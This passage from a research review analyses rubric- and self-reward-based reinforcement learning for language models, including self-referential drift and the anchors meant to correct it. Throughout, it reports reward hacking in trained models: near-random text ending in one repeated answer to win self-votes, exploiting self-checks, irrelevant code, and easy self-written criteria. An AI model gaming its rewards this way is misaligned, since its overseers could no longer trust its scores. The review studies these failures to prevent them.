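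The type of criterion also mattered. GPT-3.5's ratings agreed strongly with human ratings only for conventions. For depth, details and style, the human ratings either fell or leveled off after one revision. A rubric of such broad qualities leaves most of the standard to the judge, even if people wrote the rubric.

### Training on self-agreement

Models can also score their own answers by vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each math problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached the most common answer. They trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when they trained with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly twice the starting level, then collapsed while the reward jumped. By then the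 model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so its solutions agreed with each other and earned the reward whether or not they were correct.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Under all five, performance rose and then fell. Even with the most stable settings for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. How it collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities favored very short answers, while rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.

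He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its initial answer without changing whether it was right. This fits *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which proves that rewarding the majority answer drives its probability toward 1 even if that answer is wrong.

Wrong votes can still produce useful training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to batching. Each update combines the gradients from many prompts, and at practical batch sizes a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out.

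To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the correct labels for answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

| Labels | Share wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
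| Flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flipped by a shared rule about length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flipped by the same rule, more often | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Its error rate was 20.4 percent, the same as with random flips, but its errors all favored short answers, so they accumulated.

This result is the most useful one here for thinking about rubrics. A false claim about one fasting trial affects the rubric for one prompt, and unrelated mistakes in other rubrics may offset its influence on the model. A preference for tidy section summaries can enter thousands of rubrics and push the model in the same direction each time. Drift toward a style should therefore do more damage than the same number of scattered factual errors. But not every shared preference is serious. A learned reward model with its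 own consistent preferences still produced a cosine of 0.982, presumably because those preferences mostly matched correctness.

The cancellation also doesn't guarantee a good result over a full run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and measured how often the majority answer out of 64 was right on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. Training with voted answers raised this from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training with the true answers raised it to 84.5 percent. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

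Researchers disagree about whether freezing the source of the labels helps. Shafayat and colleagues took votes only from the initial model, which made training more stable with little loss of performance. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as current ones but provided far less of the correct update. These findings can both be true because the first concerns stability over a long run and the second concerns the value of individual steps. A frozen copy of the policy might likewise be a more stable rubric generator without producing better rubrics.

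Other safeguards monitor the vote itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the samples. According to this survey, the reward still comes from the model's own answers. He et al. had more success with a task where checking was much easier than solving. Their model combined given numbers to reach a target, then checked its own arithmetic. The accuracy of its checks fell around step 200 as the policy exploited them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. A policy may therefore be able to judge whether a report states an effect size. The essay ratings suggest it would be worse at judging whether the report has depth.

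### Differences from rubric training

A model can win a vote by giving the same answer to every question, but it is harder to satisfy a rubric written for one prompt with a repeated answer. A template report would fail a criterion that requires the results of a particular fasting trial, and about half of RLER's evolving criteria include a specific fact. Generic criteria protect less against this because one template can meet them on every topic.

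Unlike voting, a rubric generator that reads rollouts can also respond to an exploit during training, as RLER did with irrelevant Python code. But the generator has to respond before the exploit appears in every rollout in a group.

Most of these experiments also used the same model to answer and to score, roles that rubric systems often separate. RLER and OnlineRubrics use outside models, so a policy's bias toward its own style matters only if those models share it. EvoLM and RACE are closer to self-rewarding, although their judge is frozen. The gaps may also differ in size in rubric systems, because Xu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both found less bias in stronger models, and the strongest model they tested was GPT-4.

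Finally, people can read a rubric. If a generator starts adding criteria for crisper summaries, they can see the change in the text, whereas the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* grew more lenient while its prompt stayed the same. Omissions and changes in how a judge applies the same words are harder to spot by reading.

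## Training runs with and without an external anchor

The most direct test for self-referential drift is to train the same policy with and without an anchor. Several research groups have come close to this, but none set out to measure drift, and in every case another anchor stayed in place or something else also changed.

### Detecting exploits without a reference answer

Li and colleagues tested the value of CARE's GPT-4.1 reference answers by training with and without them, using only the Adaptive branch, the part of CARE that looks for exploits. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each rollout with GPT-4.1's answer. In the other, it had to recognize exploits without a reference answer. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for three passes over the same 9,000 prompts.

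Arena-Hard-2.0 scores answers to difficult user requests by comparing them with another model's answers. InfoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements and counts how many an answer meets. The FollowBench figure is the percentage of answers that met every constraint in the instruction.

| Training | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
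| Fixed rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| Adaptive branch, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Adaptive branch, with reference answers | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Without the reference answers, the InfoBench score fell from 82.9 to 77.4, below the 81.2 for fixed rubrics, so unanchored updates were worse for instruction following than no updates. On Arena-Hard they were better, scoring 4.4 against 2.0 for fixed rubrics. OnlineRubrics, which also has no reference answer, likewise beat fixed rubrics on Arena-Hard but did worse on InfoBench. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for OnlineRubrics on the instruction-tuned version of the model.

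An audit of individual decisions suggests why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed every exploit the Adaptive branch reported, and people reviewed a sample of 200 cases. The human reviewers agreed with 99.1 percent of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's judgments when it had seen the reference answer and 67.1 percent when it had not. The two models both agreed with 95.2 and 65.3 percent, respectively. They had also selected the reference answers, so they may have favored judgments based on those answers, but the human figures are similar.

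Wrong detections are especially harmful in CARE because a rollout loses its whole reward if it is judged to violate a prohibition. This veto helped when detection was accurate, since replacing it with ordinary averaging lowered InfoBench from 82.9 to 80.8. No run removed both the veto and the reference answers, so it isn't clear how much of the fall to 77.4 came from bad detection and how much from the veto magnifying its effect.

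A false alarm prohibits something legitimate in the policy's best answer, so these mistakes move the rubric away from the policy's habits, whereas self-referential drift moves it toward them. Habits are more likely to enter through the Chase branch, which can turn a rollout's apparent advantage into a criterion, but Li and colleagues did not run that branch without reference answers. The ablation is therefore good evidence that even a much larger model can write bad criteria when it has nothing to compare a rollout with, but weak evidence that such criteria come to reflect the policy's habits.

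### Gains over longer runs

Drift should get worse with time, so scores throughout training are more informative than a final score. Li and colleagues tracked their policies for 300 steps. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the policies' answers to 300 other prompts with GPT-4.1's answers, presented in random order.

The win rate was lowest with fixed rubrics, where it peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline to about step 220. With the Chase branch alone, the win rate rose quickly at first but peaked around step 200 and then fell. With the Adaptive branch alone, it stayed stable at a lower level. Only full CARE kept improving, reaching a win rate of 47 percent. In three repeat runs of full CARE, the win rate averaged 24.0 percent at step 100, 35.3 percent at step 200 and 45.0 percent at step 300. The three win rates were identical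 at step 100 and again at step 300, which is surprising for separate training runs.

The decline under the Chase branch looks most like drift, and it happened with an anchor in place. Li and colleagues consider it consistent with accumulated errors in the rubric, but they can't tell whether the faults were in the original criteria or in those the branch added. Fixed rubrics also led to a decline, so the original criteria alone could explain this one.

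Their appendix has a formula for how such errors accumulate. In an idealized version of training, for a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻,

final log odds of y⁺ over y⁻ = starting log odds + sum of η × (true quality gap) + sum of η × (rubric's error in that gap)

where η is the strength of each update and the sums run over all updates. Suppose a report on intermittent fasting that mentions a retraction is truly better than a tidier one by 0.10, but the rubric's preference for tidiness shifts the gap by 0.15 the wrong way. With η = 1, each update lowers the log odds of the better report by 0.05, and after 20 updates its odds are 37 percent of what they were. If someone corrects the rubric after ten updates, the next ten raise the log odds by 1.0, and the better report ends with about 1.6 times its original odds. A consistent error therefore does lasting damage only if nobody fixes it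 in time. Li and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't prove that any particular way of updating a rubric reduces the error.

A more basic problem with the win rates is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the answers that guided CARE's criteria and the answers that CARE's policy had to beat. A policy that imitated GPT-4.1 perfectly would win about half the time, so the rise from 24 to 45 or 47 percent could also result from successful imitation. To address this, Li and colleagues compared the policy with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which had no part in training. The win rate rose from 16 percent before training to 30, 52 and 69 percent at steps 100, 200 and 300, and InfoBench scores also improved at each of these points. CARE's progress therefore seems real. But they ran this comparison only for CARE's policy, so the claim that it keeps improving while the others decline still depends on comparisons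 with GPT-4.1.

DR Tulu (Shao et al.) reports a longer comparison, over 2,500 steps, between a version trained with only the persistent, search-based criteria and one that also had evolving criteria based on rollouts. The evolving criteria improved the average score on HealthBench and two research benchmarks by up to two points, and the advantage grew during training. The difference is not large, but its direction is reassuring, since serious drift in the evolving criteria should have made the advantage shrink or reverse. However, the loop was well anchored, because GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria with access to the retrieved documents and the persistent criteria stayed in the reward throughout.

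### Narrowing outside the training domain

EvoRubrics comes closest to the two-run test. Its full version and its self-supervised variant share a base model, a training set of medical questions and a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. They differ in whether physicians' rubrics help determine the rubric generator's reward.

The results below are for Qwen3-4B. The two medical scores are percentages of the available points, and RaR-Medicine consists of medical questions not used in training. FollowBench is outside medicine, and its score again counts the instructions for which the model met every constraint.

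| Version | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 |
| After supervised warm start | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 |
| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics, with physician rubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 |

On HealthBench, the source of the training questions, the self-supervised variant kept most of the gain. On the other two benchmarks, it scored more than 13 points below the base model, while the anchored version scored above the base model. Drift would produce this pattern of improvement on familiar questions and losses elsewhere.

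Most of the loss, though, came before reinforcement learning, when the model was fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. This warm start accounts for about 10 of the 14 points lost on RaR-Medicine and 9 of the 13 lost on FollowBench. The self-supervised loop then lowered each score by about 4 points. Training on fixed physician rubrics, which were independent of the policy, lowered scores by 3.5 points on RaR-Medicine and 6.3 on FollowBench.

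DR Tulu's runs with static rubrics also lost ground outside their training domain. Shao and colleagues trained an early version for 500 steps on questions about scientific literature, with three kinds of rubric:

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all prompts | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
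| Written for each prompt without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written for each prompt from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three sets of rubrics raised scores on ScholarQA, the benchmark closest to the training questions, and lowered them on ResearchQA. Only the rubrics from search results avoided a noticeable loss on HealthBench and DeepResearchBench. A model can evidently become narrower even when the criteria are unconnected to its own outputs, so narrowing alone is poor evidence of self-reference.

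The ablations in *EvoRubrics* include a better comparison, in which the rubric generator was frozen after the warm start. Every ablated version, including this one, scored at least 46.6 on RaR-Medicine and 45.2 on FollowBench, compared with 41.7 and 34.5 for the self-supervised variant. Outside HealthBench, then, freezing the generator worked better than training it on signals from the loop. Because neither generator had physician rubrics to guide it, this is the strongest sign in these experiments that self-referential training of a rubric generator does harm.

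The comparison still uses single runs, and single runs in this setting vary widely. OnlineRubrics scored 8.0 on HealthBench with Qwen3-4B, far below the untrained model, and 37.7 with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B, fixed physician rubrics stayed within about a point of the warm-started model on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench, so the narrowing they caused in the smaller model mostly disappeared. There was no self-supervised run at that size. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gains could come from learning its preferences.

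*EvoRubrics* reports drift in the criteria themselves. The researchers tested whether generated rubrics could identify the human-preferred answer in each of a set of pairs. On safety questions, rubrics from the self-supervised generator led to the right choice 53.75 percent of the time, compared with 28.80 percent for the base model and 35.00 percent for the anchored generator. The paper concludes that self-supervised training drifts toward the safety concerns common in medical data. However, another table gives 57.50 percent for the warm-started model, before the loop began, so the shift came from the warm start and the loop slightly reduced it. The safety subset is also small, at about 80 pairs judging by the scores.

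Fixed instructions can also narrow a rubric. The generator's prompt includes a worked example of ten criteria about medication, most of them about caution and professional advice. One published rubric is for a user who wanted references from systematic reviews on elimination diets for children with ADHD. Its first ten criteria follow the worked example almost line by line, with identical point values, and only the eleventh concerns finding systematic reviews. A reader who hadn't seen the prompt could easily mistake the repetition for drift.

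The researchers also tested whether the rubrics were useful as advice by putting them into a base model's prompt before it answered HealthBench questions. With rubrics from the untrained generator, the answers earned 26.33 percent of the available points. Rubrics from the anchored generator raised this to 27.87 percent, while those from the self-supervised generator lowered it to 24.69 percent. The self-supervised generator had been rewarded for helping answers improve by its own criteria, so a small decline by the physicians' standards is the expected result of self-referential drift. However, a difference of 1.6 points from one run is weak evidence.

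### Criteria from the policy or its starting model

With Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, writing the evolving criteria and judging, Shao and colleagues report a gain of 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Both figures are slightly too high, because the four scores before reinforcement learning average 54.5, not the printed 53.9. The gains are really 3.9 and 5.1, and most of the improvement was on one benchmark:

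| Writer and judge | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | +13.5 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

The Qwen version gained an average of 0.8 points on the three benchmarks other than ScholarQA, compared with 2.3 for the GPT version. ScholarQA scores citations as well as content, and both versions received a separate reward for citations during the first 650 steps. Shao and colleagues found in another run that turning this reward off made little difference, so the reward probably doesn't explain the gain on ScholarQA by itself.

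This loop was also only partly closed. Qwen3-8B replaced only the judge and the writer of the evolving criteria, so the persistent criteria that GPT-4.1-mini had written from search results apparently stayed in the reward. The policy had learned from GPT-5's research sessions before reinforcement learning began. Qwen3-8B was frozen, so the way it wrote and applied criteria could not change along with the policy. The run shows that evolving rubrics can work without a stronger model to write and apply them. Shao and colleagues leave to future work the more demanding experiment, in which the model in training writes and applies the rubrics itself.

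Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, had the policy write its own criteria while it was in training. Qwen3-8B-Base first writes a rubric for the user's instruction and then an answer, as parts of a single output. A frozen judge scores the answer on the policy's rubric and on one from OpenRubrics, an existing dataset:

reward = 0.3 × (score on the dataset's rubric) + 0.5 × (score on the policy's rubric) + 0.2 × format

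Yu and colleagues also ran versions with only one of the two rubric scores. The table gives an average over three instruction-following benchmarks and results on EvalAgent, which applies expert criteria from the web to open-ended tasks. For the last column, Qwen3-8B used the policy's rubrics to judge answers from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Source of the rubric reward | Instruction following | EvalAgent | Accuracy when rubrics guide a judge |
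|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm start) | 53.22 | – | 71.74 |
| Dataset rubrics only | 56.81 | 47.77 | 74.55 |
| Policy's own rubrics only | 57.17 | 43.02 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 50.12 | 73.63 |

When trained with only its own rubrics, the policy followed instructions as well as it did when trained with the dataset's. But its rubrics became worse guides for judging other answers, leading to 68.13 percent accuracy, compared with 71.26 percent for rubrics from the untrained base model. Of the results here, this one most clearly shows criteria getting worse as a general standard when nothing outside the policy anchors them. Training with the dataset's rubrics prevented this decline, even though the judge applied them only to answers and never compared them with the policy's rubrics.

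The result is only half of what drift requires, because the policy itself improved on independent benchmarks. Yu and colleagues suggest that self-written rubrics turn into cues that help the model organize its own answers, which would make them useful to the policy but less useful to anyone else. They also credit these rubrics with making answers more consistent with the model's stated criteria. But on their consistency measure for IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, self-written rubrics alone raised the score from 58.9 to 69.0, and dataset rubrics alone raised it almost as much, to 68.7.

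*Think-with-Rubrics* also rewards easy criteria, because each rollout contains its own rubric. If two answers are equally good, the one with easier criteria gets the higher reward, so training makes easy criteria more common. RLER instead scores all eight rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, so an easy criterion that they all meet gives none of them an advantage.

Yu and colleagues anticipated this and included a term in the format reward that depends on the number of criteria, n:

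max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5)

The reward for the number of criteria in the policy's rubric is highest at ten and reaches zero at five and fifteen. Removing this term while keeping both rubric scores reduced the average number of criteria on EvalAgent tasks from 8.3 to 4.5, and the EvalAgent score from 50.12 to 45.62. The remaining criteria were broad and merged several requirements. Scores on two of the simpler benchmarks hardly changed, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. The reward included the dataset's rubrics throughout, but they did not prevent this, perhaps because they apply to the answer and don't directly govern how the policy writes its own rubric.

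The runs were short, with the best results after about 90 steps, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat them, so they could easily have missed a slow drift.

### Criteria that must predict correct answers

When a task has a known solution, that solution can be used to determine which criteria count. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called RLCER. A single model solves math problems and writes criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate frozen model checks whether each attempt meets them.

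A criterion counts only if it passes two tests across several attempts at the same problem. Some attempts must meet it and others must not, and meeting it must have a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the right answer. The model's reward for writing criteria is the share of them that pass. Its reward for solving a problem is

(1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong) + (reasoning score from 0 to 1)

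A right answer therefore always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, however stylish its reasoning. This is a much stronger guarantee than a rubric for a research report can offer.

The correlation test is less strict than it sounds. If four of eight attempts are right and a criterion unrelated to correctness applies to four of the eight, it will apply to at least three of the right ones about 24 percent of the time, giving a correlation of 0.5 or higher. These chance matches differ from problem to problem, so their effects should partly cancel, as unrelated label errors do when many prompts share an update. A habit that regularly accompanies right answers is harder to exclude. If the model tends to write longer when it is stuck, a criterion that rewards brevity will often pass, even if brevity doesn't help.

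Sheng and colleagues report that RLCER improved math performance more than training on final answers alone, and that rewarding the model for valid criteria increased the improvement. They also describe self-written criteria as useful when the solver gets no reward for right answers. But known answers determine which criteria are valid, so this anchor can influence training even in that case. ARCO, the method for multi-step agents, also ties its criteria to correct outcomes.

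A report on intermittent fasting has no single right answer to correlate with the criteria, so no comparable check exists. Even for math, the rule, like RLER's, rejects any criterion that no attempt meets, however important.

### What each anchor corrects and what it costs

| Anchor | What it can correct | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference answer for each prompt | Exploits and omissions that the reference avoids | Omissions in the reference, and its style | A strong model's answer to every prompt |
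| Expert rubrics | Criteria that don't help by the experts' standards | Anything the experts left out | Expert time |
| Search results | False or missing facts in the criteria | Preferences in style, and errors in the sources | Searches, and a model to read the results |
| Known solutions | Criteria unrelated to success | Habits that tend to accompany success | Works only for tasks with checkable results |

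A reference answer is especially useful for the shared blind spot. If GPT-4.1's report mentions the retracted fasting trial and none of the policy's reports do, CARE can add a criterion about it. Unlike RLER, CARE doesn't delete criteria for lack of variation, so this one can still be in the rubric when a later report mentions the trial. But GPT-4.1 was given the prompt's original rubric when it wrote each reference answer, so an omission in that rubric could easily carry over into the reference.

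Both methods lengthen training moderately. CARE took 449 seconds per training step, 41 percent more than the 318 seconds for fixed rubrics. It needs only one comparison per prompt, however many rollouts there are. Training with EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours, 78 percent more than the 33.9 hours for fixed physician rubrics. Most of that increase comes from scoring every answer on every generated rubric, which the self-supervised variant also has to do. Dropping the physicians' rubrics would therefore save little computing time. It would mainly save the work of writing criteria for 4,000 prompts.

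A policy may also pick up the habits of its anchor. Li and colleagues warn that reference answers and model judges can pass on their biases and "over-reward stylistic conformity." They checked whether each reference answer met its rubric, invented facts or contained unsafe content. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 both accepted 93.8 percent of the original 10,000, and human reviewers passed 199 of the 200 they sampled from the final set. An answer could pass all of these checks and still have many of GPT-4.1's mannerisms.

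There is some evidence that CARE's gains were not mainly stylistic. Its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher when adjusted for stylistic features such as length and formatting (11.8) than without the adjustment (10.7). Direct imitation also scored much lower. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the GPT-4.1 answers, it scored 1.3 on Arena-Hard, and the instruction-tuned version dropped from 3.5 to 1.7.

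Adjusting for length and formatting can't remove subtler preferences, such as which caveats an answer includes or how confident it sounds. If GPT-4.1 ended every fasting report with advice to see a doctor, the Chase branch could make that advice a requirement, and comparing the finished policy with GPT-4.1 would not reveal the problem. Repeating a CARE run with reference answers from an unrelated model would help measure this effect, because any differences in habits between the two policies would probably come from the anchors.

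## How criteria and policies change during training

A loop can improve its policy without reference answers, expert rubrics or known solutions. EvoLM provides the best evidence for this. It also reports how its criteria changed over 1,000 steps, split evenly between training the policy and training the rubric generator.

### EvoLM's results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with EvoLM and with several other sources of reward, for 500 policy updates each. They tested the policies on twelve benchmarks, including the coding test HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, the only one that covers open-ended answers to user requests. Rubric-ARM, in the table below, is a rubric generator and judge that other researchers had trained on labeled preferences. Skywork is a reward model that gives each answer a single score.

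| Source of reward | Average of twelve | Average without HumanEval+ | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 42.2 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| Rubric-ARM | 67.5 | 66.5 | 78.4 | 35.9 |
| Skywork | 59.7 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |

EvoLM has the highest average, but its lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics falls from 2.6 points to 0.3 without HumanEval+. Scores on that test ranged from 71.9 to 88.8 among EvoLM's own ablations. The comparison omits Qwen3-8B's scores before training, so it doesn't show how much any of the policies improved.

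Scores on these benchmarks also seem to depend little on rubric quality. In one ablation, Li and colleagues rewarded the generator only for leading the judge to the preferred answer, with no reward for correct formatting. By the end, only 23 percent of its rubrics had the required format, yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly more than in the main run.

On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended writing, EvoLM's rubrics led to a score of 42.2, compared with 45.9 for rubrics from the untrained model. Scores on this test vary between EvoLM's ablations, so a 3.7-point gap in single runs is weak evidence of harm. Still, training the rubric generator brought no gain on AlpacaEval, the closest of the twelve tests to the tasks that need rubrics.

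Tests of the rubrics themselves are more encouraging. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with expert rubrics on 58 to 59 percent of answer pairs, while GPT-4.1's agreed on 52.5 percent for HealthBench and 51.0 percent for ResearchQA. When Li and colleagues excluded ResearchQA pairs that the experts' rubrics scored almost equally, agreement rose to 68.7 percent for EvoLM and 65.3 percent for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-1.7B applied all the generated rubrics, so the test favors criteria that a small judge can follow, and EvoLM had trained its generator with that judge.

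Li and colleagues then froze the generator and used its rubrics to train two other policies. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 with these rubrics and 64.4 with GPT-4.1's, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 and 45.7. The gain for Llama suggests that the generator had learned more than Qwen3-8B's mannerisms. But neither policy did better on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-4B scored 30.4 with the generator's rubrics and 30.5 with GPT-4.1's, and Llama scored 18.4 and 22.6.

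The rubrics transferred less evenly to other judges. On RewardBench 2, training the generator raised accuracy from 39.7 to 62.4 percent with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but only from 40.5 to 43.9 percent with OLMo-3-7B. With Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 30.1 to 28.7 percent, although it rose on another test, JudgeBench. The generator may therefore have partly learned wording that suits Qwen models.

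Li and colleagues came close to testing self-reference in an ablation that used separate models as policy and rubric generator. The rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0 to 48.4 percent, while the policy's average stayed at 69.3. They suspect "a mild self-evaluation bias" in the shared model, which may write criteria that its own answers naturally satisfy. However, the separate generator still learned from the policy's answers, so the ablation removed only the shared weights.

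EvoLM's main result comes from temporal contrast alone, although the paper's method section gives a random mix of pairs as the default. An appendix confirms this, and the headline average of 69.3 matches the run with temporal contrast alone, while the mix averaged 67.8. The policy did well even though temporal contrast can reward any habit that is becoming more common, which is evidence against the idea that this rule quickly ruins training.

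### When the model writes the answer key

Li and colleagues generated rubrics for the same 100 prompts throughout the main run. The criteria became longer and more concrete:

| | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a criterion (characters) | 59 | 84 | 112 |
| Criteria with a specific expected value | 6.9% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| Criteria that check a constraint | 7.5% | 15.9% | 20.3% |
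| Criteria that are only a short label | 23.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Criteria per rubric | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The final rubric gives 80 percent of the weight to a criterion that the answer is 144. This is an advantage when the number is right, because a small judge model can check for 144 much more reliably than it can follow a proof.

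But the generator has to work out 144 from the question alone, using the same weights that the policy uses to answer. If it makes a mistake, attempts are graded against the wrong answer. An attempt that gives the same wrong answer could then earn the full score of 1, while a correct attempt could earn at most 0.2.

A mistake by the generator does more harm if the policy tends to make the same one. If the generator makes a random slip, few of the policy's eight attempts will match it. Nearly all of them lose the same 0.8, and GRPO cancels this shared penalty. If the generator makes an error that Qwen3-8B usually makes, most attempts will match it, and training will make correct attempts rarer. This is similar to rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, except that the target here is a single answer.

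Most of these keys are probably right for school mathematics, since EvoLM's policy scored 94.5 percent on the MATH benchmark. It scored only 30.5 percent on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Criteria for a research report depend more on such facts, and a generator without search must recall them.

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a check that the embedded values are correct. The percentages come from text patterns, which would match a wrong area of 140 as well as the correct 144. The patterns also match numbers copied from the prompt, such as a required number of paragraphs, so the 19.3 percent includes criteria that don't contain the model's own answers. Even a correct value can come with an ambiguous explanation. At step 500, the rectangle rubric described 144 as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2," which could also mean 288.

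Li and colleagues attribute the change to the training objective, since concrete criteria help the judge separate two answers. The generator's instructions must also have contributed, because for math and factual questions they call for a criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to" a given value with a weight such as 0.8. The rectangle rubric already contained the value 144 at step 100. With an earlier prompt that lacked this instruction, the share of criteria with specific values rose only from 5.1 to 7.3 percent, and the average rubric grew from 4.9 to 11.4 criteria instead. That run apparently also had a simpler reward, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

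More detailed criteria can still omit something the user asked for. In another prompt, the user asks for a 500-word article with placeholders for personal anecdotes and for quotes from community leaders. At step 100, the rubric gave 10 percent of the weight to the word count. The final rubric has three criteria, whose weights add up to 1, and none covers length. Two of them also call for anecdotes and quotes instead of placeholders, which could reward the policy for inventing quotations.

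A third user feels constant dread and asks for help understanding it. At step 100, the largest weight, 40 percent, went to explaining what dread is. By step 1,000, 60 percent went to a criterion for offering coping strategies. Chat assistants often offer such strategies whether or not the user wants them, so the shift could be drift toward the policy's habits, but it could also reflect a reasonable view of what helps an anxious person. Distinguishing the two would require tracking how often the policy offered coping strategies over the course of training.

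### Tied scores in a rerun of EvoLM

Criteria can become more concrete and still fail to separate the policy's answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, which introduces RACE, reports a rerun of EvoLM's schedule, with eight answers to each of 100 fixed prompts scored at five points in training. All eight answers received the same score for 32 percent of the prompts at step 200, 27 to 29 percent from step 400 to step 800, and 44 percent at step 1,000.

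The policy also made little progress in the second half of the run, with its average on five benchmarks rising only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. The rise in ties from 32 to 44 percent could partly be chance, since it was measured on only 100 prompts, but the benchmark scores also suggest that the loop was running out of useful signal.

The rerun's rubrics differed from those in the EvoLM paper. At step 1,000, they averaged 5.2 criteria of about 60 characters each, and 14.5 percent of the criteria contained specific values. At the end of the original run, rubrics averaged 3.0 criteria of 112 characters each, and 19.3 percent contained specific values. Yet the two policies had almost the same average score on the same five benchmarks, 60.7 for the original and 61.0 for the rerun. This kind of training therefore doesn't always lead to long, detailed criteria, and the move to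 such criteria made little difference to these scores.

RACE attributes such ties to weak criteria unless the answers are nearly the same in wording and meaning. But different answers can deserve the same score. For example, eight solutions to the rectangle problem may use calculus, algebra or symmetry and all arrive at 144. RACE would treat their tie as a failure of the rubric and then reward the generator for finding a difference between two of them. If no important difference exists, any criterion that separates them must rely on a trivial one.

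Ties in RACE's training were mostly due to saturation, with every answer scoring at least 0.8 in 95.5 percent of tied groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 percent. These figures are equally consistent with a policy that has mastered good criteria, easy criteria, or a lenient judge. The paper doesn't report how many ties RACE attributed to the answers and how many to the rubric, which would have helped narrow down the explanation.

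RACE kept ties from becoming more common, with 24.2 percent of groups tied around step 50 and 22.4 percent around step 700. Its policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, against 71.3 for EvoLM. Its rubrics also did better on RewardBench 2 when GPT-5.4 applied them, with 65.7 percent accuracy against 63.4 percent, so the improvement did not depend on the small judge used in training.

The gain in policy scores looks fragile, however. It nearly disappeared when the researchers shortened the target length of the training phases or lowered the target share of groups to filter out; the average score was 71.4 in both cases. They also took the baseline scores from earlier work instead of rerunning those methods.

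### Three rounds of DR-Rubric

In DR-Rubric's bootstrap version, Mei and colleagues gave the policy more control over its criteria by having it research and write them. They tested each round on three research benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU).

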